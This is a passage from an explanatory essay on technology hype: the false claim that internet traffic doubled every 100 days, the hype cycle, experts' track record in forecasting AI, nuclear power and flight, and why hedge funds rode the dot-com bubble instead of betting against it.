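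| September 2000 | UUNET's chief operating officer | Internet usage over five years | Doubling every three months |
| Late 2000 | O'Dell, in an email | Traffic | Doubling every year |

Part of the confusion came from mixing up traffic, which is what people send, with capacity, which is what the lines could carry. UUNET also measured capacity oddly. According to a company source whom Galbi cites, it multiplied bandwidth by distance, so a network that grew from 100 to 1,000 miles at the same speed counted as ten times bigger.

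The claim had once been roughly true. In *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (1999) found that traffic had doubled each year in the early 1990s, grown about a hundredfold over 1995 and 1996, and returned to doubling yearly in 1997. The Commerce Department's figure relied on data that ended in late 1996, just as the spurt ended.

The two researchers reached their estimates with fairly simple checks. About 20 million home accounts were each online for some 25 hours a month, downloading about 5,000 bits a second, which came to roughly 1,000 terabytes a month. They also added up traffic at the public exchange points where networks met, and found it had risen from about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 to 1,200 in December 1997. They noticed, too, that a WorldCom executive, John Sidgmore, had said in one interview that internet revenue was doubling each year while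 the bandwidth of UUNET's links was growing tenfold, even though its prices had barely fallen.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.5 in a year and about 25,000 in four years. Traffic that doubles every year grows by a factor of 16 in four years. Odlyzko and Coffman expected rapid growth and doubted only the 100-day rate. They called a yearly doubling fantastically fast by industry standards and expected data to overtake telephone calls in the United States around 2002.

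More than a dozen companies built large networks relying on the higher figure, according to Dreazen. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in 2001 that companies had laid 100 million miles of optical fibre around the world in two years, for $35 billion. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, estimated that the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States grew fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, while better equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

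His figures also show how the error worked. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private company lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, and telephone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. If those two kept growing at the same rates and the internet doubled every year, total use would rise fourfold in four years. If the internet instead doubled every 100 days, total use would rise about 2,500-fold in the same period, and a planner who believed that would have thought a 500-fold expansion too small.

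By 2002 companies were using 2.7% of the fibre installed in the United States, and the price of bandwidth had fallen by an average of 65% in each of the previous two years. Many of the builders went bankrupt, although some of the surplus fibre was used later. Odlyzko (2008), in *Technology manias*, judged that about $100 billion of long-distance fibre was a waste.

### Why the engineers kept quiet

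Many people inside the industry knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked a mailing list of network engineers what they had believed at the time, and published his *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*. Newcomers, and people at small companies whose own traffic was growing rapidly, had tended to take the claim seriously. Veterans at large networks had been sure by the late 1990s that it was wrong, and one spoke of taking UUNET's statements "with a rock of salt". They knew because they saw how much traffic UUNET exchanged with their networks, and heard from salespeople and equipment suppliers.

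Engineers who doubted the claim about internet growth gave several reasons for not saying so in public. At Genuity, a network company, senior managers had decided that outsiders might take a denial as a sign that the company was losing customers to UUNET. Other engineers felt it would be disloyal to criticise a colleague in a small profession. The claim was also useful, because it had pushed equipment suppliers to work faster in the mid-1990s. It later helped engineers win budgets, since expansion plans get little scrutiny when people believe the internet is growing explosively.

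Odlyzko saw this for himself at AT&T. Late in 2000 the managers of its internet service were telling customers that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, although AT&T's own researchers had published the true rate. Odlyzko convinced the managers at a meeting, but many of those present seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold a year while total traffic was doubling, so its market share was doubling. The managers could no longer argue for more money on the grounds that AT&T was falling behind. Odlyzko saw a parallel in top managers' false belief that data networks were usually congested. Engineers who knew better found it easier to justify upgrades if they left that belief uncorrected. "Few people were lying" about congestion, he wrote, but many had reasons to keep top managers deluded.

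The claim's best-known critic gathered these recollections a decade later, and not everyone shared his interpretation. Jessica Yu (2010) recalled in the same discussion that the figure described UUNET's own traffic over a limited period, and thought it unfair to assume that anyone had meant to mislead. WorldCom made a similar defence in 2002, saying the figure referred to its network's capacity.

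It is also uncertain how much the claim mattered. Kevin Werbach, a former FCC official, told Dreazen that blaming it was like blaming the man who fired the starting pistol for the deaths of the sprinters. The failure of Global Crossing, another builder of fibre networks, is some evidence for his view. According to Odlyzko, the company claimed only that traffic was doubling each year, which was about right, and it went bankrupt too. Companies that planned for a yearly doubling could still build too much between them if each expected to win most of the new business.

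### The hype cycle

The best-known picture of how excitement about a technology develops is the *hype cycle*, which Jackie Fenn introduced in 1995 as an analyst at Gartner, a consultancy that advises companies on what technology to buy. The curve plots expectations over time. A breakthrough or launch sends expectations steeply up to a "peak of inflated expectations", after which they drop into a "trough of disillusionment". They then rise more gently up a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where the technology is in ordinary use.

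Fenn first meant the curve to warn buyers against adopting too early, she said in an interview reported in the book chapter *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*. Over time Gartner presented it more as a guide to timing, and the trough came to look like a good moment to adopt. The chapter argues that analysts force promoters to justify their claims by placing technologies on a curve or ranking their suppliers, though it concedes that researchers have yet to show how far buyers' decisions have changed.

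The evidence that technologies follow the hype cycle is thin. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (Van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors, and found that the patterns varied a lot. *Patterns of expectations for emerging sustainable technologies* (Alkemade and Suurs, 2012) collected more than 5,000 public statements about clean transport fuels made between 2000 and 2008. But that study found signs of hype-cycle dynamics in all three fuels it covered, according to *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023).

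Shi and Herniman also point out that nobody has settled what the hype cycle's vertical axis measures. Gartner's own analysts have described it as both expectations and visibility, and researchers have used patents, press coverage and internet searches as proxies. A technology can be visible because people are angry about it, so visibility can rise without expectations rising. With several measures to choose from, a researcher who looks for a hump will often find one.

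*Modeling Hype* (2026), which also describes the evidence as mixed, simulates the curve arising without any outside shock. In the simulation, press coverage inflates expectations beyond what the technology can do, disappointment slows adoption, and adoption recovers as the technology improves. This makes the pattern plausible under some conditions, but its depth and timing depend heavily on how strongly the press responds and how fast people learn.

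That explanation depends on the technology improving, which does not always happen. Gartner's curve always recovers, although the company's charts mark some technologies as likely to become obsolete before they reach the plateau. Those labels are forecasts by Gartner's analysts, and the shape of the curve does not help anyone else predict whether a technology that has just disappointed everyone will recover. People who judge from the examples they remember will mostly think of technologies that recovered, because those are the ones still used and talked about.

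## Do experts in a technology judge its prospects better than outsiders?

Experts usually know best how well a technology works today, but they are much less reliable about its future, and they err in both directions. Eminent scientists expected a computer to become chess champion thirty years sooner than one did, and others dismissed atomic power nine years before the first reactor ran.

### The certainty trough

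The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how American engineers made nuclear missiles more accurate, and how anyone knew they had succeeded. Test missiles flew from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but in a war missiles would have crossed the Arctic, where gravity pulls slightly differently. Engineers therefore had to infer wartime accuracy from the tests.

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie reported that people's confidence in this inference depended on their position. The guidance engineers knew its weak steps and had some doubts. Officials who relied on the accuracy figures without producing them were the most confident, while supporters of rival weapons, especially manned bombers, doubted the figures most. MacKenzie graphed uncertainty against how far people were from producing the knowledge. He named the curve the *certainty trough* because uncertainty dips for the committed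 users and climbs steeply for the people he called alienated.

MacKenzie argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that other research showed a similar pattern. He found it too simple to expect the people closest to a technology to trust it most and the ignorant to fear it. His own work on computer safety suggests the same. In *Knowing Machines*, he observed that pilots who have seen automated equipment work perfectly for thousands of hours may stop checking it, while designers have generally thought computers dangerous and added backups. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe described a similar wariness in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them".

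The graph is a sketch, though, and MacKenzie did not measure anyone's certainty. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post by a member of a reading group, objects that politics, more than distance from the technology, determined who doubted the missiles. For example, Barry Goldwater, who wanted more bombers, made the missiles' unreliability an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. MacKenzie, quoted in reading notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare, lists both larger warheads and a more dovish defence policy among the causes that uncertainty about accuracy served.

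The engineers may also be less aware of a technology's flaws than the graph implies. Myanna Lahsen interviewed climate modellers and observed them at work, and found that they were sometimes worse than the users of their models at spotting the flaws. She also found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contribute to one model. Duede and Evans (2024), in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science*, argue that scientists who share data, methods and collaborators grow more certain of their results as those results become less likely to be reproducible.

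The network engineers who knew in the late 1990s that internet traffic was not doubling every 100 days fit MacKenzie's pattern well, but they were judging a present fact rather than the technology's prospects. Someone who knows all of a technology's weaknesses may still not know how soon engineers will fix them, what the product will cost or how many people will want it.

### Why experts promise too much

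Researchers need money before they have results, so they have to promise what it will achieve. These promises also attract students, and investors if a researcher starts a company. The economist Charles Manski, quoted in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), wrote that the scientific community rewards strong new findings, while an impatient public rewards simple analyses with clear recommendations. Both rewards tempt researchers to assume more than they can defend. Scientific American's *The Downside of Tech Hype* lists universities alongside venture capitalists, entrepreneurs and consultants as having professional incentives to hype technology.

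According to *A Sociology of Expectations*, failed promises have severely damaged the credibility of whole professions. That risk does little to restrain any one researcher, because a laboratory that makes modest promises may lose its grant to a bolder rival and will still suffer from the backlash if the rival fails.

People who think a technology is hopeless seldom spend their careers on it, so its experts would tend to be optimistic even if they had no financial reason to be.

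### Ten years to a chess champion

Artificial intelligence had several booms before 2000, and its leading researchers made unusually precise forecasts. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, at a banquet of American operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve how organisations run. In the text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), they forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. They also expected most psychological theories to take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

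Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the evidence they relied on. Their own program could find proofs of mathematical theorems, another could tell an O from an A, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, someone who had read about the chess program recalls laughing at the forecast because "I knew too much about chess". A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov.

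A rough calculation shows why the date was hard to guess. A chess player has about 35 legal moves, so looking four half-moves ahead (two by each side) means examining 35⁴, or about 1.5 million, positions. Programs can skip lines that a sensible opponent would never allow, which at best reduces the number to about 2,500, but each further half-move still multiplies the work by about six. One program of 1957 looked four half-moves ahead, while Deep Blue usually looked about twelve. The extra eight multiply the work by about 1.5 million, which requires about 20 doublings of computer speed, or some 40 years if speed doubles every two years. Understanding the 1957 program would not have told a forecaster how far ahead a program must look to play like a champion, or how fast computers would improve.

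Many computer scientists were less optimistic than Simon and Newell. In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would reach human-level intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, fewer than a third expected this by 1992, nearly a third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. The famous early forecasts came from a few people who chose to make them in public, so they make the field look more optimistic than it was.

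### Two reports that ended a boom

Machine translation had an earlier boom. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences, and the Georgetown linguist Léon Dostert suggested that practical translation might be three to five years away. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had been among the first full-time researchers in the field, was one of the best-known doubters. In 1960 he pointed out that to translate "the box was in the pen", a computer must know that a box can fit inside a child's playpen but not inside a writing pen.

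In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which US government research funders had set up, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation, and twice as expensive. It also found no shortage of translators, which was a question about demand that linguists and programmers had no special ability to answer. American funding for machine translation largely stopped, although the committee had recommended more research on language and computing. ALPAC was right that useful general machine translation was not in sight. Free online translation reached the public three decades later, and the loss of funding may have contributed to the delay.

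In Britain, the sceptic was an outsider, James Lighthill, an applied mathematician known for his work on fluids. The Science Research Council asked him to assess AI, and in a paper published in 1973 he reported that no part of the field had achieved the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical argument was that a method that solved a toy problem could fail on a slightly larger one because of the "combinatorial explosion", the same multiplying of possibilities that slowed chess programs. Michie and the American AI pioneer John McCarthy argued against him in a televised debate, but the government ended its support for AI research at most British universities.

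### The warning of 1984

By the early 1980s companies were buying *expert systems*, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The best known, R1, chose the components for customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment. Japan had started a national "fifth generation" computer project, and the US defence research agency DARPA had answered with its Strategic Computing programme.

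AI researchers discussed where the boom would lead at the 1984 meeting of their American association. Drew McDermott of Yale described an "AI winter" in which, within five years, DARPA's driverless vehicles would fail, the Japanese government would give up, start-ups would close and researchers would rename their projects to hide the connection with AI. He thought this unlikely. The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), includes no speech by Marvin Minsky, although histories often attribute the warning to him and Roger Schank, as does *AI winter*, an encyclopaedia article archived in 2014.

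Schank, also at Yale, was the most worried. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them," he told the audience. He was worried about large companies rather than the press. He expected them to staff AI groups with people who had read one book on the subject, lose patience with the results, and complain to senior officials at the Defense Department. Schank had founded a company himself. A DARPA official had just told him that the agency had more money than there were scientists to spend it on.

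John McDermott, who had built R1, disagreed. He found that customers often expected less of a system than he did, and he thought disappointed people would simply become better informed. When someone in the audience asked for other successful systems, he named several but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them. DARPA's Ron Ohlander expected many failures and a shake-out among companies, but enough successes to keep government money coming. DARPA had abruptly cut its research on speech understanding in the 1970s, and Ohlander put the chance of a repeat at "nil".

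The market for Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for AI programs, collapsed in 1987, partly because ordinary computers had caught up. Strategic Computing cancelled new spending on AI the next year, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals. Schank had correctly predicted that funding would fall. But many companies kept using their rule-based programs, so it was wrong to conclude that the technology was worthless.

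Schank and John McDermott were both leading researchers with access to much the same evidence, but they reached opposite conclusions. Ohlander, who funded research and relied on its results, was as confident as the certainty trough would suggest. McDermott was also confident, although the trough would suggest more doubt in someone who had built the most successful system.

### Counting the forecasts

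Anecdotes cannot show whether experts usually do better than other people, and the best-known attempt to measure this was flawed. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, most commonly 15 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts' predictions contradicted one another and looked just like non-experts' predictions and past failed ones.

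Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the comparison with non-experts was based on a mistake. Armstrong and Sotala's data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala and Armstrong accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them.

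| Who made the prediction | Arrival in 10–25 years | Arrival in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but people trying to build human-level AI seem to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. This could be because optimists choose to work on it, or because working on it teaches people something about its prospects. The table does not show which explanation is right. It also does not show whose forecasts were more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not yet come.

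Experts are not always more hopeful than the public. In a 2017 survey described in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, Toby Walsh asked 849 people, including AI researchers, robotics researchers and non-experts, when computers would do human jobs as well as people. The researchers gave later dates than the non-experts.

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators on politics and economics to give probabilities for tens of thousands of possible outcomes, then checked their forecasts against events. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than someone who called every outcome equally likely, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than well-read outsiders. Events that the experts called impossible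 happened about 15% of the time. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and revised their views readily did better than those who explained everything by one big idea. Journalists tended to prefer the more overconfident experts.

Technology may be easier to forecast than politics because its trends can be steadier. Richard Albright (2002) asked a panel to assess 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those on computers and communications. Kahn and Wiener were general futurists, so in this case outsiders did well at forecasting a steadily improving technology.

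### When experts were too gloomy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". His view was reasonable because physicists split nuclei by firing charged particles at them, and nearly every particle missed, so the process used far more energy than it released.

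Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Germany for London, read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and thought of a way round the problem. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those two could split two more nuclei, and the reaction would continue without a beam of particles. About eighty doublings would split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not yet know which element would behave this way. German chemists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942. Rutherford had correctly assessed every method he knew of, but he wrongly assumed there were no others.

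Aviation provides two similar cases. In 1903 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that large flying machines faced a basic obstacle, because doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four. The arithmetic is right, but designers can save weight with hollow or braced parts and gain lift by flying faster. The Wright brothers, by then the leading experts, flew that December, but they had been too pessimistic as well. Wilbur later said that in 1901, after disappointing glider trials, he had told his brother that nobody would fly for fifty years.

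AI has had such cases too. Marvin Minsky was too optimistic about the field as a whole and too pessimistic about the approach that eventually worked best. In 1967 he predicted that researchers would largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. Two years later he and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of their connections, could not perform certain basic tasks. The proof was correct, but they also guessed, wrongly, that adding layers would not help much, and many researchers moved to other approaches. In 2012 a network with many layers won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of today's AI descends from that kind of network.

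The board game Go is a later example. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

Experts have also underestimated how quickly technologies become cheaper. Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts of the cost of energy technologies, including solar panels and wind turbines, with their actual costs in 2019. Nearly all the forecasts, whether from experts or statistical models, underestimated progress, and the experts' forecasts were less accurate.

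### Optimism or overconfidence?

A forecaster is optimistic if events usually turn out worse or later than she expected, and overconfident if the ranges she gives are too narrow. Suppose experts make 100 forecasts, each with a range of dates that they are 80% sure will contain the actual date. If 20 of the actual dates fall outside their ranges, the experts judged their own uncertainty well. If 50 fall outside, half before the range and half after it, the experts were overconfident but not optimistic. If 45 of those 50 fall after the range, the experts were both.

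There is stronger evidence that experts are overconfident than that they are generally optimistic. Tetlock measured overconfidence directly, and Rutherford and Simon were both overconfident, though they erred in opposite directions. The case for a general bias towards optimism rests largely on well-known failures, which writers choose because they make good stories. The energy forecasts, which are a systematic sample, erred towards pessimism. Optimism does seem common among people who are promoting their own project and need money for it, as Schank admitted of himself.

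Overconfidence can also show up long before anyone knows the outcome. Suppose ten experts each name a five-year period and say they are 80% sure that a technology will arrive within it, and no two of the periods overlap. At most one expert can be right, whenever the technology arrives, but if their confidence were justified, about eight would be.

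## Why do investors who doubt a boom still buy into it?

An investor who thinks a technology's shares cost too much still has to guess when they will fall, which even experts do poorly. A doubter who acts too early can lose clients, a job or a whole fund before prices fall. Some doubters therefore avoid the shares. Others buy them and plan to sell before the fall, which economists call *riding a bubble*.

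### What it costs to bet against a boom

The direct way to bet against a share is *short selling*. An investor borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them to the lender.

Suppose a fund holds 100 million of its clients' money and sells 400,000 technology shares short at 100 each, a bet of 40 million. The manager rightly thinks the shares are worth only 50, but first they rise by 30%. Buying them back would now cost 52 million, so the fund has lost 12 million, or 12%, while rival funds that own the shares are up. Her bet has also risen from 40% of the fund to 59%, because a short position grows as the share price rises, and the loss has shrunk the fund.

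Now suppose a quarter of the clients leave, taking 22 million with them. The manager buys back half the shares to bring the bet back to about 40% of the remaining money. Then the price falls to 50, as she had always predicted. The table ignores the fee for borrowing shares.

| | All clients stay | A quarter leave after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fund after the 30% rise | 88 million | 88 million |
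| Fund after withdrawals | 88 million | 66 million |
| Shares still sold short | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Fund after the fall to 50 | 120 million | 82 million |
| Gain for a client who stayed throughout | 20% | 9% |

The clients who left lost 12% on a bet that was correct. If every client had left, the fund would have closed with the same loss. When the manager buys shares back at the top, she adds to demand and helps push the price further above what she thinks the shares are worth.

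Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, explained why clients behave like this. Textbooks define *arbitrage* as buying something in one market and selling the same thing for more in another, with no risk and none of one's own money, but real trades need money. Shleifer and Vishny imagined two contracts on the same German bonds, one priced at 240,000 marks in London and the other at 245,000 in Frankfurt. An investor who buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one must put down a deposit, and if the Frankfurt price rises to 250,000 before the two prices meet, he must pay in another 5,000. An investor with enough money can wait, but most people who know a market this well invest for clients, who see only the loss.

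It is reasonable for those clients to leave. A loss may be bad luck, or it may mean that the manager is less able than they thought, and they cannot tell which. Shleifer and Vishny put the response in a simple formula:

money next period = money now × (1 − sensitivity × loss)

If sensitivity is 1, a 12% loss shrinks the fund by 12%, but if it is 3, the same loss shrinks the fund by 36%. (In the example above, sensitivity is about 2.8.) Managers therefore have the least money when prices are furthest from fundamental value, which is when they could make the most. Managers who foresee this make smaller bets from the start. These *limits to arbitrage* let a wrong price persist even if every well-informed trader knows it is wrong.

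Limits to arbitrage seem to matter more when prices are too high than when they are too low. Someone who thinks a company is too cheap can buy all of it and live on the profits, whatever others think it is worth. There is no equivalent for a company that is too expensive. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, compared shares with large company-specific price swings, which make them risky to bet on, with steadier shares. They found strong support for limits to arbitrage as an explanation of overpricing, but none as an explanation of underpricing.

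### When doubters stay away

Most doubters stay out of the market instead of selling short, so optimists set the price. Suppose 1,000 investors value a share at amounts spread evenly from 50 to 150, and each would buy one share at any price below their own valuation. If only 200 shares are for sale, the 200 most optimistic investors buy them and the price settles at about 130. The average valuation is still 100, and four in five investors think the price is too high.

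If the founders now sell another 300 shares, the price has to fall to 100 to attract enough buyers, even though nobody has changed their mind. NYU Stern described the internet boom similarly, with many very optimistic individuals buying shares and less optimistic owners selling an immense new supply. In February 2000 internet companies made up 6% of the value of American public companies but 20% of the trading.

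This explains how doubts can go missing from prices. It does not explain why anyone would buy a share they thought overpriced.

### Waiting for the others to sell

Investors who doubt a boom may still buy into it because they hope to sell just before the others do, as in a 2003 model by Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier. In the model, the price collapses only when enough traders sell, and no single trader can bring it down. The assumption that no trader can do this alone is realistic. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Brunnermeier and Nagel, 2004) points out that the largest hedge funds seldom had more than $20 billion, while Nasdaq shares were worth over $5 trillion in 1999.

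Suppose a share rises by 4% a month while the boom lasts, cash earns 0.5% a month, and at the end of the boom the share drops at once to what it is worth. An owner who waits another month earns 3.5 percentage points more than cash if the boom continues. If it ends, she loses the overpriced part. She should sell only when the chance of a collapse in the coming month is above a certain level, which depends on how overpriced the share is:

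| Price compared with value | Chance of collapse above which she should sell |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 15% |
| 2 times | 6.5% |
| 3 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 4.2% |

In the model, traders can't tell how soon the price will collapse, because they discover the overpricing at different times and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. Suppose there are thirty equal groups of traders, one group finds out each month, and the price collapses when twenty groups have sold. Everyone plans to sell the same number of months after finding out.

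Maria reaches her planned date and the price has not collapsed, so her group must be one of the first twenty, but she has no idea which. If it is the twentieth, its sale will end the boom and she should not wait. The chance of a collapse in the coming month is therefore about one in twenty, or 5%. According to the table, she should hold on as long as the price is less than about three times the value.

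With these growth rates, the price takes about 32 months to get there. Each group holds its shares for about a year after discovering that they are overpriced, so the first group sells in month 13 and the twentieth in month 32, when the price collapses. The other ten groups also know by then that the shares are overpriced, but they haven't sold, and they lose two thirds of their money.

By month 30 every trader knows that the share is overpriced, but the boom continues because no trader knows that all the others know it too. Traders in the thirtieth group may think they are the first to notice. The old argument against bubbles, in which traders reason back from the last day of trading, fails here because they do not share the same information. A public event that everyone sees at once can end the boom even if traders learn almost nothing from it, since it gives them a date on which to sell.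 News ends a cascade, by contrast, by changing people's estimate of the odds.

The model depends on somebody continuing to buy as prices rise, as does another that De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann published in 1990. In the 1990 model, some investors always buy after a price rise. Better-informed traders who get good news buy more than it justifies, push the price above the share's value, and sell to these trend-followers the next day. In both models, owning an overpriced share is profitable only if less sophisticated buyers are predictable.

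### What hedge funds held between 1998 and 2000

Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, are better placed than most investors to bet against a bubble. They may borrow and sell short, and their managers keep a share of the profits. American law requires any institution that manages more than $100 million of shares to report its holdings every quarter, and few people had noticed that this included hedge funds. Brunnermeier and Nagel collected the reports of 53 hedge fund managers, whom they picked from lists published before 1998 so that the sample would not favour funds that later did well.

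To identify overpriced shares, Brunnermeier and Nagel ranked Nasdaq shares by price relative to sales and took the top fifth, because many internet companies had no profits to compare with their prices. That group quadrupled in value in about two years to March 2000, then lost more than half of the gain by the end of the year. The table compares the group's share of hedge funds' shareholdings with its share of the whole market.

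| | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 (Nasdaq peak) | 31% | 21% |

Hedge funds cut back their technology shares in the first half of 1999. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the investments at Soros Fund Management, said afterwards that his firm had called the bursting of the bubble too early. The proportion of these shares in hedge funds' portfolios exceeded other investors' by the most in September 1999, and over the next five months the shares almost doubled. By the end of 2000 the funds held about the same proportion as everyone else.

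The reports leave out short positions, which might have offset the funds' technology holdings. To check, Brunnermeier and Nagel looked at the funds' monthly returns and found that the funds gained when technology shares beat the market, as net owners would. Even the specialist short sellers did not target technology shares in particular until after July 1999, and they managed only about 0.3% of hedge fund money.

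Brunnermeier and Nagel concluded that hedge fund managers knew technology share prices would eventually come down and traded accordingly. If the managers hadn't realised that the shares were overpriced, they should have lost as much as everyone else. Technology shares peaked at different times, and in the quarter before a share's peak hedge funds owned an average of 0.54% of the company. By the end of the peak quarter they owned 0.40%, and their holdings continued to fall. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter, while copies of their other holdings beat similar shares by almost nothing.

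That claim is probably too strong. The study covers only twelve quarters, and the 4.5% is barely distinguishable from luck. Managers who understood individual companies well could have sold the right shares at the right time without any opinion about the sector. The funds also still had one and a half times the market's weighting in the sector when the Nasdaq peaked, so many of them didn't get out in time.

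Brunnermeier and Nagel also assumed that technology shares were in a bubble. Franke and Löffler (2018), in *A Long-Run Performance Perspective on the Technology Bubble*, followed these shares from the peak of March 2000 onwards and found no conclusive evidence that they did worse than their risk would justify. They suggest that investors may instead have priced the shares too low in the early 2000s. If so, the hedge funds traded well but were not exploiting a bubble.

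### Tiger, Soros and Tony Dye

Julian Robertson had built Tiger Management into a hedge fund firm worth about $20 billion. He and Druckenmiller had similar amounts in technology shares at the end of 1998. In 1999 Robertson sold nearly all of his, and at least one of his funds seems to have bet slightly against the sector. But after its own early bet against the sector failed, Soros raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its shares to about 60% in the third quarter of 1999.

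Investors put new money into Soros's Quantum Fund. Robertson's clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of his Jaguar Fund in the last three months of 1999, although he had lengthened the notice period from three months to six. In March 2000, as technology shares began to fall, he announced that he was closing his firm, Tiger. Quantum was still heavily invested in technology shares when prices fell, and its clients left too. Druckenmiller resigned in April, but Soros's firm survived.

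Jaguar and Quantum fit Shleifer and Vishny's theory closely, but they are limited evidence for it. Tiger, which ran Jaguar, had other troubles, including large losses on the Japanese yen in 1998 and a big stake in the airline US Airways, which did badly. Omega Advisors, another of the five largest managers in the study, also held few technology shares, yet it stayed in business. Brunnermeier and Nagel had complete figures on clients' money only for Jaguar and Quantum.

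Fund managers who doubt a boom can lose their jobs just by staying out of it, even if they sell nothing short. Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew Fund Management in London, which managed pension money. From the mid-1990s he kept a lot of it in cash because he thought shares cost too much, and newspapers called him Dr Doom. He avoided technology shares, his results fell well behind those of rival managers, and pension funds took their business elsewhere. He lost his job shortly before the Nasdaq peaked. In early 2003 London's main share index was lower than in 1996, when he was already warning about prices.

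Warren Buffett also avoided internet shares, and the share price of his company, Berkshire Hathaway, fell by about half between mid-1998 and March 2000. But Berkshire's shareholders cannot withdraw their money from the company and can only sell their shares to someone else, so Buffett never had to sell anything and could wait.

People remember Robertson and Dye partly because prices fell so soon after they left. In 2014 hedge funds run by Robertson's former staff owned shares such as Facebook, Amazon and Tesla, and seemed determined not to repeat his mistake, according to Euro2day's *Tiger Cub funds hit in tech-led stock slide*. They lost heavily that March, and one of the best-known funds fell by 8.7% in a month. But a decade later all three shares were worth several times as much, so a manager who refused to own them in 2014 would have been wrong, and might have lost his clients too.

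Milton Friedman had argued since the 1950s that informed speculators keep prices sensible. In 2001 he admitted, "Had I followed my own advice, I would have lost my shirt", a remark that Brunnermeier and Nagel included in their slides on the study. The slides also include a question from 1999, when a hedge fund manager's wife asked him why he thought investors were irrational but expected them to become rational just when he had gone short.

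### Who bought and who sold

Nagel blamed the bubble mainly on individual investors. He told Stanford GSB's *When it's Rational to Buy Irrationally Priced Stocks* (2005) that there were enough day traders for hedge funds to predict their behaviour and profit from it. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) examined who had bought technology shares, mainly those of software and computer service companies. It combined institutions' quarterly reports, including those of 688 hedge fund firms, with Nasdaq's records of who was on each side of a trade.

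| Share of net purchases of technology shares | While prices rose, January 1997 to March 2000 | While prices fell, April 2000 to March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |

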